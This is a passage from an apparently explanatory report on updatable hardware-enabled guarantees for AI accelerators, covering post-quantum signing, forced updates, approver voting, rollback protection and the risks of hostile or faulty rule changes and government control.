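None of these voting rules help if an attacker can forge signatures. Someone who broke the signature scheme could forge all the approvals needed to change the rules on every device that used it.

Large quantum computers would break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which are older but still widely used, so Petrie and Aarne recommended quantum-resistant signatures in 2025. The matter has since become more urgent. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (advisory quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). This could include an accelerator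 with an RSA key in its permanent circuits.

Hash-based signatures, one of the two main replacement schemes for signing firmware, rely on the difficulty of working backwards from a hash to the data that produced it. In the simplest version, the signer generates many random secrets and publishes their hashes. To sign a file, the signer reveals some of the secrets, and the file's hash determines which ones. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed secrets and comparing the results with the published values. Each set of secrets is safe for only one file, because a second signature would reveal more of them, and a forger might combine secrets from both signatures to sign a different file. To sign many files, the signer therefore uses a Merkle tree, which joins many one-time keys under one short public key.

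LMS and XMSS, two schemes that the NSA approves for signing firmware and software, require the signer to record which one-time keys it has used. Restoring an old backup could cause the signer to use a key twice. SLH-DSA needs no such record because it chooses from so many keys that dangerous reuse is extremely unlikely, but its signatures are larger. According to NIST's Dang, signatures in the smallest standard version are 7,856 bytes, which is too large for many applications. Six of them would add only 47 KB to a firmware update, so size is hardly a problem here.

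A draft by Moody and Dang (2026), *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases*, proposes smaller signatures that devices can check faster, with a limit of 2^24 (about 16.8 million) signatures per key. An approver who signed an update every ten minutes, a rate Dalrymple wanted to be possible, would reach that limit in 319 years. Signing a separate daily licence for each of 100,000 devices would reach it in 168 days, so licences would need their own keys. In an online discussion of firmware signing, a chip developer named Jade reported having already produced chips that use SLH-DSA.

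Lattice-based signatures use a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the private key is a set of short steps between points, and the public key describes the same grid in a way that hides those steps. ML-DSA, the main lattice-based standard, uses grids with an algebraic structure that makes the calculations more efficient, but an attacker may find a way to exploit that structure. The NSA allows ML-DSA for any kind of signing.

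### HAWK and the lattice results of 2026

In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK, a newer lattice-based signature scheme, among those still being considered as future standards. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model developed with a researcher who did not specialize in lattices. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that halved the effective key size. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work to find the private key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. That version was a practice target for attackers, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the larger versions remained impractical to break.

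HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that one of them, Léo Ducas, says a secure version is still possible but not efficient enough to compete. He adds that earlier attacks had come very close and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the review process worked as intended. But the scheme had survived two years of expert review, less time than many accelerators stay in use. The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, the price of two or three accelerators.

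In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind current standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than expected as one dimension of the problem increases. ML-DSA keeps that dimension fixed at 256. The new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-DSA, so it is much worse than known attacks. The panel expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will threaten the standards. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack on any mainstream lattice scheme that would run on ordinary computers.

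On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now.

That advice is reasonable for software, where a company can switch schemes later. For a key that has to stay in a chip for years, hash-based signatures look safer. The device already relies on a hash function to identify the update file, so using these signatures adds little else that could fail.

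CIRG encourages combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. Each approver could sign every update with both a hash-based and a lattice-based key, and the device could require both signatures to be valid. A forger would then have to break both schemes. Having each approver use only one of the schemes would be weaker. If five of nine used ML-DSA and the other four used SLH-DSA, breaking ML-DSA would yield five forged approvals, and a state with a genuine SLH-DSA key could add the sixth.

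CIRG also recommends making each scheme quick to replace. On a flexHEG, replacing one means changing the signer list, and the approvers have to authorise that change with the old keys while those keys are still secure. A device that was in a warehouse during the change would still accept signatures from the old keys when somebody switched it on, including any that an attacker had since learned to forge.

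## How can updates be forced, and how can they be limited?

After approvers sign a new rule, a device's owner can still choose not to install it. This does little harm if devices only prove claims. As Petrie and Aarne point out, each attestation shows which version of the rules it refers to, so the other parties can reject an outdated one. But a device that has to block forbidden work needs some way to make its owner update.

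### Expiry dates and licences

The simplest way to force updates is to put an expiry date in each one. The guarantee processor compares that date with a clock inside the enclosure and blocks the accelerator once the date has passed. Three months is the usual example, but Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only one month, so that bugs get fixed quickly. Lifetimes could lengthen as the firmware becomes more stable, and shorten again if AI begins to change faster than the rules.

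Petrie and Aarne describe an alternative in which each licence is time-limited and sets the lowest firmware version that may run. Suppose devices run version 12 and the current licence permits version 12 or later. When the parties adopt version 13, the next licence permits only version 13 or later. Once the old licence expires, a device still on version 12 stops until its owner installs the new firmware. Owners need new firmware only when the rules or the code have changed, and most renewals are a short file.

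Both methods need a reliable measure of time. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* calls for a real-time clock protected by the tamper sensors. A cheaper option is a cycle counter, but it measures only how long the chip has been running, so an owner could leave 10,000 accelerators switched off for a year and still have three months of use under the old rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports to reduce this risk. A real-time clock looks like the better choice, since a tamper-responsive enclosure usually needs a battery anyway.

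Someone can carry either kind of file into a data centre that has no internet connection. For more frequent deliveries, the data centre could use a data diode, a link that physically lets data flow only inward, so licences could enter but model weights could not leave through it. If every device accepts the same file, the approvers can broadcast it without learning who receives it.

### How long an old rule can survive

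With three-month lifetimes, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. The table shows how much computation 100,000 H100s could do at 40% of their top 8-bit speed in that time and in shorter periods.

| Update lifetime | Computation possible under the old rule |
|---|---|
| Three months | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One month | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One week | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| One day | 7 × 10^24 FLOP |
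| Ten minutes | 5 × 10^22 FLOP |

If the parties lowered a cap from 10^26 FLOP because they had found models trained with that much compute to be dangerous, an owner with this cluster could still train six of them before the change took effect. With a one-week lifetime, the owner would have time to do only half of one training run. With the ten-minute interval that Dalrymple wanted to be possible, the owner would gain almost nothing by delaying the update.

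Short lifetimes cause problems, however. Any break in delivery that outlasts the interval stops the whole data centre. Approvers who sign every ten minutes would also have to keep their keys on connected machines, where the keys are easier to steal. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day, so without correction it could be wrong by ten minutes after about a year.

Petrie and colleagues would make the lifetime of each update adjustable, so that the parties could shorten it when necessary. But the shorter lifetime would arrive in an update, and an unwilling owner could ignore that update until the current one expired. Parties that want to be able to react within a week therefore need one-week lifetimes in place before an emergency begins.

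In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues also considered a gentler way to press owners to update: up-to-date devices could be designed not to work with outdated ones, or not to send them frontier models. They were unsure whether this would be enough. It would have little effect on an owner who kept an entire cluster on the old version and already had the models it needed.

### Rollback protection and the advantage of updating last

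An owner could install version 13, attest that it had done so, then restore version 12 and train a model that the new rules forbid. Rollback protection prevents this. Installing version 13 raises the version counter in the device's secure memory to 13. The counter cannot be lowered, and the device will not start firmware with a smaller version number.

Aarne and Petrie describe an awkward side effect of this. Suppose two rival states receive a stricter update on the same day. One installs it immediately and cannot go back. The other waits almost three months, and until then it alone can do the work that the new rule forbids. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the other.

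One remedy would be to give each update a start date as well as an expiry date. Owners could install version 13 early, but their devices would keep applying version 12's rules until that version expired everywhere. Nobody would then gain by installing last. However, new rules could not take effect before the old ones expired, so this would suit routine changes better than emergencies.

### The Update Framework

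Software distributors face similar problems. The Update Framework, the open-source system mentioned earlier for its handling of signer lists, protects against several attacks that closely resemble ones a flexHEG could face.

| Attack | In ordinary software | On a flexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | An attacker supplies an older version with known flaws | The owner restores looser rules |
| Indefinite freeze | An attacker keeps supplying the same outdated files | The owner withholds new rules |
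| Fast-forward | An attacker sets the version number so high that later updates look old | A saboteur blocks all later rule changes |
| Mix-and-match | An attacker combines files that were never current together | The owner combines new firmware with an old, higher cap |
| Key theft | A thief steals fewer keys than the threshold | A thief tries to forge a rule change |

The framework counters freezing with signed records that soon expire, so a computer that stops receiving fresh ones can tell that something is wrong. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from a software-signing project, calls these "heartbeats" by far the most controversial part of the framework and describes the threat they address as fairly narrow. For a flexHEG, though, freezing is the main threat. A warning is useful on an ordinary computer, where the user normally wants the update and the attacker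 controls the download, but a flexHEG has to stop working because its owner may be the one withholding the update.

The framework also gives different keys different powers. Its most powerful keys can stay offline, while a weaker key on a connected machine signs the frequent records. Approvers could do the same by signing rules rarely, with well-guarded keys, and using a separate key for frequent licences. Someone who stole the licence key could keep an old version running but could not write new rules. The key's legitimate holder could still stop every device by issuing no licences, so several parties would need to share that power.

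The Update Framework describes fast-forward attacks, in which a file's version number is so high that no later update can exceed it. Such an attack would be particularly serious for a flexHEG. If approvers signed such a file by mistake, every device that installed it would reject all later versions and lock permanently when the file expired. Designers could reduce this danger by limiting how much the version number can increase in one update.

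Expiry must not reset the counter either, or an owner could let a device expire on purpose and then install an older version. VMware describes a test for a similar case in the framework's reference software. The test confirms that an expired record still counts when the software checks for a rollback.

The framework is good evidence that these mechanisms can work together, but it does not show that they would withstand an owner with physical access to the machine. Uptane, a standard for securing software updates in vehicles, is a closer precedent because it covers large fleets of hardware that has left the factory. However, chip owners may want to block updates, which most drivers have no interest in doing.

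### When the approvers cannot agree

If every approver has to sign an update and negotiations fail, expiry dates will eventually lock all the devices. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the current version without changing it.

If an extension needs m signatures from n approvers, any m of them can keep the old rules in force, and any n − m + 1 can prevent an extension. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so making it harder to prolong old rules makes it easier to shut everything down. With three approvers and m = 1, one approver can prolong the rules, but all three must agree to block an extension. With m = 2, any two approvers can do either.

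Suppose three approvers, A, B and C, must all sign any new rules. Version 12 of the rules takes effect on 1 January and expires on 1 April. In February, A and B propose a lower cap, but C refuses. The three agree on version 13 on 15 May.

| Arrangement | From 1 April to 15 May | After 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Lock-down | All devices stop for 44 days | Devices restart with version 13 |
| (b) One approver can extend | C extends version 12 to 1 July, and work continues under the old cap | Owners can stay on version 12 until 1 July |
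| (c) Two approvers can extend | Work continues if A or B joins C; otherwise all devices stop | As in (b) if there was an extension, or (a) if there was not |
| (d) Baseline ruleset | Small jobs and approved models keep running, but frontier training stops | Full use resumes with version 13 |

If owners write off a $40,000 accelerator over three years, a lock-down of 100,000 accelerators costs them about $3.7 million a day in lost value, or $160 million over 44 days, not counting lost business. The approver that can best afford the stoppage has the most bargaining power, whatever the merits of its proposal.

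Letting one approver extend a version avoids the stoppage but largely defeats the purpose of expiry, because C could extend version 12 every three months and never accept the lower cap. Requiring two approvers lets A and B put pressure on C, since C needs one of them to keep its data centres running. Aarne and Petrie point out that some people might welcome such leverage if a group used it to demand more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. But A and B could also use it to demand C's technology.

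The baseline ruleset does the least damage, because hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models while the states argued. It would also make a veto over new rules easier to defend. Aarne and Petrie describe the view that frontier development should stop unless all major stakeholders consent to it. This is much more plausible if the stoppage affects research but not the chips that serve users. A rule that two approvers can extend, with a baseline that takes effect if they don't, looks like the best of these combinations, provided that engineers can build the baseline.

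### Secret extensions

An approver could also abuse extensions without anyone noticing. Suppose one signature is enough, and all three approvers sign version 13 on 15 May. C then secretly signs an extension of version 12 to 1 October and uses it in a few of its own data centres. The devices there cannot detect that version 13 exists.

One of the three remedies Aarne and Petrie offer is to require more signatures for an extension, so that C needs an accomplice. With only three approvers, this also lets two of them hold up the third, as in the example.

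A second remedy is for every device to attest to the version it is running. Once a device has installed version 13, rollback protection keeps it from returning to version 12, so an attestation to version 13 continues to rule out version 12. But C could report that 5,000 devices had been lost in transit when they were running version 12 in a secret data centre.

The third remedy is the signing device described earlier, which numbers its signatures and will not sign conflicting updates. For example, after signing version 13 to apply from 15 May, it would not sign an extension of version 12 beyond that date. If the other parties had seen signatures 41 and 43 but not 42, they could ask to see the missing one.

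This fails if C has another copy of the key. Petrie and Aarne note that proving an approver has not signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. Each approver would therefore have to generate its key inside a signing device that the others had inspected, and account for every backup.

A public log of signed updates could help too. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) proposes a decentralised update system that makes software releases transparent and avoids relying on any single party. A flexHEG could accept an update or extension only if it came with proof that several independent witnesses had published it. C could still sign an extension, but could not use it secretly unless enough witnesses colluded. The witnesses would confirm only that the file was public, so they would not need to agree with the rule. The proof could travel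 with the file to a data centre that had no network connection.

Such logs help only if devices or people check them. After a security incident, Chainguard, a software security company, noted that Android had such a public log but it was not yet widely used. A flexHEG could make checking the log compulsory.

### Ratchets and binding commitments

Forced updates and rollback protection together give the approvers a lot of power, because an owner cannot avoid or undo a new rule. Designers could limit this power by restricting what updates may contain.

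A ratchet lets rules change in only one direction, usually towards allowing more. Aarne and Petrie point out that the parties could create one by not forcing updates. Owners would then install only updates that left them better off, and would not have to fear a later version that made the device report to a government. But nobody could make owners fix a flaw that let forbidden work through. The approvers also could not add restrictions when new dangers appeared, or introduce new kinds of control such as licences.

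A voluntary ratchet doesn't guarantee that every rule gets looser. An update might raise the FLOP cap but add a reporting requirement, and an owner who needed the higher cap might accept both. A device could enforce a stricter ratchet on numerical limits by checking that the new cap was at least as high as the old one. Rules written as code are much harder to compare, because Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine whether one arbitrary program permits everything that another does.

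A ratchet best suits very strict initial rules, such as the broad ban after an AI disaster described earlier. Aarne and Petrie add that such rules would be less disruptive than they sound, because almost all the world's computing power would still be on unrestricted chips when the new devices appeared. For the same reason, the rules would provide little protection at first. To encourage voluntary updates, they also suggest that research devices could send advanced models only to devices with firmware recent enough to enforce safeguards on how people used the models.

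Binding commitments also limit updates, but they let an owner choose which rules to accept and for how long. Each of two rivals may want the other to commit first. Petrie and colleagues think it would be hard to program the chips to make one commitment depend on another, and suggest that the rivals take turns committing part of their fleets. If each had 100,000 accelerators and committed 10,000 at a time, neither would ever have committed over 10,000 more than the other.

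For the commitment to hold, the device must reject any firmware that would remove it early, including firmware from its owner. Security updates would have to preserve the commitment. Even this mild arrangement therefore needs a temporary limit on the content of future updates.

### Baseline rulesets

Aarne and Petrie compare a baseline ruleset to a bill of rights, because the approvers cannot later take away the computing it permits.

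One form permits any work on a small cluster. In the version Petrie and colleagues described in 2024, accelerators exchange data only very slowly by default. An owner who wants a cluster lists its members, and the guarantee processors confirm that they all have the same list and that the cluster's total speed is below a limit. They then allow fast communication within the cluster, while traffic to the outside stays slow. The limit on outside traffic could be an average over several days, so that owners could quickly load data at the start of a job and collect the results at the end. Backups that only the same cluster can decrypt could be exempt.

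The parties could choose a cluster size small enough that combining many such clusters into a forbidden training run would be impractical. They could also match the size to what anyone could build from unregulated chips, because a stricter limit would achieve little.

Either choice may become outdated. At 40% of their top 8-bit speed, 64 H100s can do about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so they would need about 62 years to reach 10^26. But if the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, the rate used earlier, then after four years, one year's work on these chips would be enough to match a model that once took 10^26 FLOP. The allowance would then permit a training run that the parties had meant to prevent, and they could not withdraw it.

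The other form permanently approves particular workloads, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. Authorities would sign each one, and devices would allow it at any scale. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips serving users could then work without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one. But a model's dangers may not be clear until long after its release, when nobody could revoke the approval. The parties would also have to decide who could grant approvals, because a state that could approve its own workloads could get around the common rules.

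A generous baseline might make lifetime extensions unnecessary, and states might accept a voting system without vetoes if they could fall back on the baseline when they disliked a new rule. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

The baseline also has to be exempt from rollback protection, because the device must always be able to return to it, even though it is an old version. If the baseline contains a bug, the approvers can publish a corrected version, but an owner who benefits from the bug can let the current ruleset expire and return to the original. Petrie and Aarne consider this a major downside. The size of the allowance is also hard to choose, because a high one leaves little for the rules to govern and a low one is almost the same as having no baseline.

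### Rules about future rules

Dalrymple's original idea needed a more general limit on updates. His device was meant never to report to an authority, but any forced update could remove that guarantee unless the first ruleset restricted all later ones.

Petrie and colleagues thought this was most likely infeasible for early devices because the parties would need a formal language for writing rules, with precise definitions of terms such as "phoning home", "backdoor" and "kill switch". The device would also need a permanent bottom layer of firmware to check each new ruleset against those definitions. No update could correct a mistake in that layer, so it would have to be right from the start. The language would have to be general enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what a ruleset could do.

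Dalrymple is more optimistic about the firmware. He says HACMS, a 2010s project of the US defence research agency DARPA, showed that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs through formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. He expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper.

Proofs that took less effort would help with the permanent layer, but it would still need precise definitions of what to block. Suppose it blocks any ruleset that makes a device send data to an authority. A later ruleset could require a licence for each large training run, and the authority could issue licences only to owners who emailed it their logs. The ruleset would pass the check because the device would send nothing, but owners would still have to report. Fairness is even harder to define. Aarne and Petrie see no precise way to write a rule that future rulesets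 must not favour or disadvantage particular states.

Narrower limits look more achievable. For instance, the permanent layer could require that the cap never fall below 10^24 FLOP, or that no update expire in less than a month. Both limits involve comparing numbers, so engineers could check them thoroughly before manufacture. As with a fixed cap, updates would have to be unable to change the code that made the comparison. Fixing more of the code would permanently reduce the kinds of new rule the device could enforce.

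## What can go wrong because the rules can change?

The buyer of a flexHEG with forced updates accepts future rules without knowing what they will be. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues acknowledged the concern that owners might have to install "arbitrarily restrictive rule sets". The table lists dangers that would be absent or smaller for a device with fixed rules, assuming that all devices recognise the same signers.

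| Danger | Who could cause it | Chips it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rules aimed at one state | Approvers with enough votes | Most of that state's fleet |
| Withheld signatures | Any approver with a veto | Every device, once its rules expire |
| Rules that spread beyond security | The approvers together, or one government that issues licences | Every device, or one owner's |
| Stolen keys or coerced signers | Anyone who controls k keys | Every device |
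| A faulty update | Programmers, by mistake | Every device that installs it |
| A hostile update | An insider or spy where the code is written or compiled | Every device, or a chosen few |
| Blocked delivery | A saboteur at the signing sites or on the network | Devices whose rules expire before delivery resumes |

### Rules aimed at one state

The approvers could target a rival openly, with a ruleset that lists the serial numbers of its devices, or they could write a rule that looks neutral. Suppose one bloc's accelerators are four times as fast as another's, and a new rule limits every training run to 20,000 accelerators. Both blocs are under the same limit, but the bloc with slower chips can put only a quarter as much computing power into a run. Aarne and Petrie fear that a coalition could throttle a rival's chips, and such a coalition could present a rule like this as a safety measure.

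A veto over rule changes is the strongest protection, but it helps only the states that have one. Limits on FLOP would be harder to skew than limits on the number of chips, though they still favour whoever has the most efficient training methods. Designers could also prevent the ruleset from reading a device's serial number or location, but it could not then enforce licences for particular devices.

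### Withheld signatures

When every approver must sign and rules expire, one refusal can stop everyone's chips. At the cost of idle accelerators estimated earlier, an approver with 10,000 would lose $370,000 a day, and one with a million would lose $37 million. The approver with fewer chips could therefore hold out for technology, money or a concession in an unrelated dispute. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which an approver that has found a way around the rules on its own chips refuses to sign, so that only its rivals' chips stop.

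An approver might also be unable to sign because of a coup, a war or a court order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines a related scheme in which several governments must approve each large training run. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is still an open question what to do when a signatory fails to respond.

The main safeguards are a baseline ruleset and extensions that need fewer signatures. Both have the weaknesses already described. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough for an operating licence. An owner's chips would then stop only if all of those states refused to sign. This protects well against coercion, but one lenient state could keep licensing an owner who was breaking the rules.

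### Rules that spread beyond security

Once the hardware is in place, adding another rule costs very little. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules can cheaply exert great power over how people use the devices.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider chip features that could verify training runs and expose smuggling. They add that chip companies might use such features to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who train AI on cheaper gaming GPUs. That use would protect a company's prices rather than international security. The range of monitored chips could also grow for legitimate reasons, because cheaper hardware may eventually be able to train dangerous models.

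A location check could help against smuggling, but it could also be used to disable devices. The device measures how long a signal takes to reach a trusted server, called a landmark, and return. A quick reply proves that the device is nearby, and a device that can't prove its location restricts itself. Whoever runs the landmark could therefore disable a device by ignoring its signals. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the signals anonymous, so that the operator can't single out a device, and using landmarks run by several states. They admit that an operator might refuse to answer anonymous signals.

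Aarne and Petrie want any agreement to cover only genuine threats to international security, with protections in national laws or even constitutions. They would also limit enforcement to specialised AI chips, not personal devices. O'Gara and colleagues recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year. These promises are useful, but the governments that want a new rule may also decide what counts as a security threat.

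Requiring signatures from several states is stronger because the device itself enforces the requirement, but it protects states from one another more than it protects citizens from their governments. A rule that models may run only with approved safeguards could block advice on making weapons, but with a different filter it could block criticism of those in power. Governments that disagree on most other issues might all sign that version.

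### Stolen keys and coerced signers

In 2022, hackers leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to sign malware. The certificates had expired, but Windows could still load drivers signed with them. If flexHEGs recognised only one signer, a similar theft could let an attacker rewrite the rules on every device.

Requiring several signatures helps a great deal if the signers protect their keys in different ways. Suppose a rule change needs six of nine signatures, and each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen each year. The chance that a thief gets at least six in a year is just over one in a million. But if six signers keep their keys in the same model of security module, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a way to extract keys from it, the risk is about 1%, or roughly 9,000 times higher. Signers should therefore use different equipment, suppliers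 and staff.

None of these safeguards protects against coercion. A powerful state could threaten smaller approvers with sanctions or the loss of military protection, and a signature given under threat is as valid as any other. The best additional safeguard is probably to publish each update and make devices wait before applying it, perhaps for two weeks. During that time, a smaller number of approvers could cancel it. The wait would also expose many key thefts, because the keys' owners would see an update they had not signed. But it would delay emergency rules too, and a state that can coerce six governments into signing an update may also be able to keep the others from cancelling it.

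### Faulty updates

On 19 July 2024, a routine update from the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest computer failures on record. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. A new file made it read beyond the end of a list in memory, which crashed the machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had already crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

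The file contained data for detecting attacks, not a new version of the program. Many customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind as a precaution, but that setting did not apply to data files. The same problem could arise with flexHEGs, whose designers may be tempted to certify the code once and deliver new rules as data. A badly formed rule could stop a whole fleet even if nobody had changed the code.

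Repair could also be harder than it was in 2024. Technicians can't simply open a sealed enclosure and delete a file, and rollback protection blocks the usual fix, which is to reinstall the previous version. The approvers could reissue the old rules under a higher version number, but they would have to collect the signatures again. Even then, a device that crashes on startup might never read the new file.

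Designers could reduce this risk by having each device keep both the old and new versions for a trial period. The device would raise its version counter only after the new version had run properly for, say, an hour. If the new version crashed, the device would restart with the old one. An owner could keep interrupting the trial to avoid the new rules, but only until the old version expired.

### Staged release and rules that bind everyone

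CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the file to a small share of machines first, and it has since adopted this practice for such files. For a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, the first stage might include 1,000. A fault that stopped every device receiving the update would then stop only 1% of the fleet. Staging is much less effective against rare faults. If a fault affects one device in 10,000, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 1,000. A two-week trial would also miss a fault that takes two months to appear.

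When an update tightens a rule, releasing it in stages gives an advantage to the owners who receive it last. In two weeks, 100,000 H100s could do about 10^26 FLOP, a complete training run under the cap used in earlier examples. Each state would also prefer its rivals' chips to be updated first, in case the update is faulty.

The parties could each contribute the same share of devices to every stage and install the new version well before the common start date described earlier. Until that date, devices would record what the new rule would have blocked without blocking it. Programmers could then find crashes and false alarms while everyone remained under the old rule. In an emergency, however, the parties would have to choose between putting a rule into effect immediately and testing it on a few devices first.

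Owners could also test updates themselves before the old version expired, and might find problems with unusual hardware or software that the official programmers had missed. But if every owner could delay an update until satisfied, the rule would no longer apply to everyone at the same time.

### Hostile updates

If a guarantee processor handles all the data passing between accelerators, an attacker could use it to delay some of the data, corrupt a few numbers or weaken the encryption that protects a model, all without stopping the chips. Slowing 100,000 accelerators by 3% would have roughly the same effect as removing 3,000 of them, worth $120 million at $40,000 each, and the owner might mistake the slowdown for a network problem.

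The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows how malicious code can get a valid signature. Spies, whom the US government identified as Russian, broke into the system that SolarWinds used to compile its network-management software. Their program replaced a source file during compilation, so the company's stored source code still looked clean. SolarWinds then signed the compiled software and distributed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, though the spies later exploited only a small fraction of them.

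Rebuilding the software independently would probably have exposed this attack, because a copy compiled elsewhere from the clean source would not have matched the signed file. For flexHEGs, each approver could compile the code on its own machines and sign only if the results were identical. An attacker would then need to compromise the build systems of at least k approvers. Petrie and colleagues said in 2024 that owners could compile updates themselves from open source code, which would let them make the same check.

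Rebuilding does not help if the malicious instructions are in the source code itself and reviewers overlook them. In 2024, a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used in Linux, released versions with a hidden backdoor. Engineer Andres Freund discovered it while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Owners of flexHEGs could look for such signs by running the same job before and after each update and comparing its speed and results.

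A careful attacker would try to recognise the test, so malicious code might act only on very large training runs, on one owner's devices or after a certain date. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, showed operators normal readings while it changed the machines' speed. Owners could detect corrupted data more reliably if the accelerators attached authentication codes made with a key that the guarantee processor did not have. The codes would use some computing power and would not reveal deliberate delays or leaks.

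### Attacks on the update channel

An attacker who can't forge an update may still be able to block genuine ones. If the approvers lost their signing equipment in a fire or a cyberattack, every device would eventually lock or fall back to its baseline. A criminal group could demand a ransom for restoring the system, and a hostile state might time the attack to coincide with a war.

The simplest defence is to renew rules long before they expire. With three-month lifetimes and monthly renewals, a device that receives every renewal on time has at least two months left. Couriers can also deliver the renewal files if the network fails. But with one-week lifetimes and daily renewals, the margin shrinks to six days, and with the ten-minute updates that Dalrymple wanted to be possible, it almost disappears. The parties therefore have to weigh how quickly emergency rules can take effect against the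 time available to recover from sabotage.

The code that receives updates is another target. It has to read a file before it can check the file's signatures, so a bug might let an attacker take over a device without any keys. This code should be as small as possible and thoroughly tested. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs of AI chips, so that one attack would work on only a fraction of them. That would also limit the damage from a faulty update, but auditors would have more designs to check.

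### What critics and proposers say about government control

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., criticized proposals for government-controlled features in GPUs. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and warns that they would create single points of failure. Reber compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car.

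Nvidia was under pressure from the US and Chinese governments. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* describes the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced that May. It would require technology for tracking smuggled chips and allow for further measures, including remote kill switches. China's Cyberspace Administration had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features and published its reply in English and Chinese.

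The company has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign customers. China objected to suspected American control, which suggests that rival states would reject a flexHEG with only American signing keys. The objection doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a device that it had helped design and whose rules it could veto. Ansari also argues that many states would find concentrated authority over remote disablement unacceptable, calling it "a single point of geopolitical leverage." There are proposals to share that authority among several jurisdictions, but Ansari finds that nobody has designed one in detail.

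Nvidia and O'Gara et al. both cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls but gave government agencies a way to decrypt them. It failed because people worried about privacy and about the chip's security. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The episode is good evidence that people will resist hardware they believe a government can use against them, but it is weaker evidence about flexHEGs, because their designs would be public and they need not give anyone access to the owner's data.

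In an appendix to their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues reply that flexHEGs would be in data centres, not personal devices, and that no government acting alone could spy on or interfere with them. They also argue that a determined government could get similar power by selling advanced chips only to licensed cloud providers and ordering those providers to monitor their customers. If states come to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology, they will probably try to control it anyway, perhaps by more intrusive methods.

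The claim that no government could act alone is reasonable for a ruleset that needs signatures from several rival states, but not for a licence that one government can refuse. The comparison with cloud providers is only partly convincing, because a government that relies on companies needs many employees to carry out its orders, and some might object, leak them or go to court. With a signed rule, a government needs far fewer people, and the rule takes effect on every device.

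Petrie and colleagues accept that the extra processor gives outsiders new ways to attack an accelerator, especially because the processor has such extensive access. They would use a simple, well-tested design and fix any flaws through updates. They also expect the enclosure and encryption to prevent some attacks that work on today's accelerators, including theft by employees.

Nvidia also supports updates that repair flaws, provided the user knows about them and consents. Publishing a flexHEG's firmware would meet the knowledge requirement, because owners could read each update before installing it. Forced updates do not meet the consent requirement, because an owner who refuses one loses the use of the chip.

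## Should the chips enforce rules or only prove compliance?

Many of the dangers of updatable rules shrink or disappear if the chips only prove compliance. The same hardware could also enforce the rules, so states that install it still have to choose between the two.

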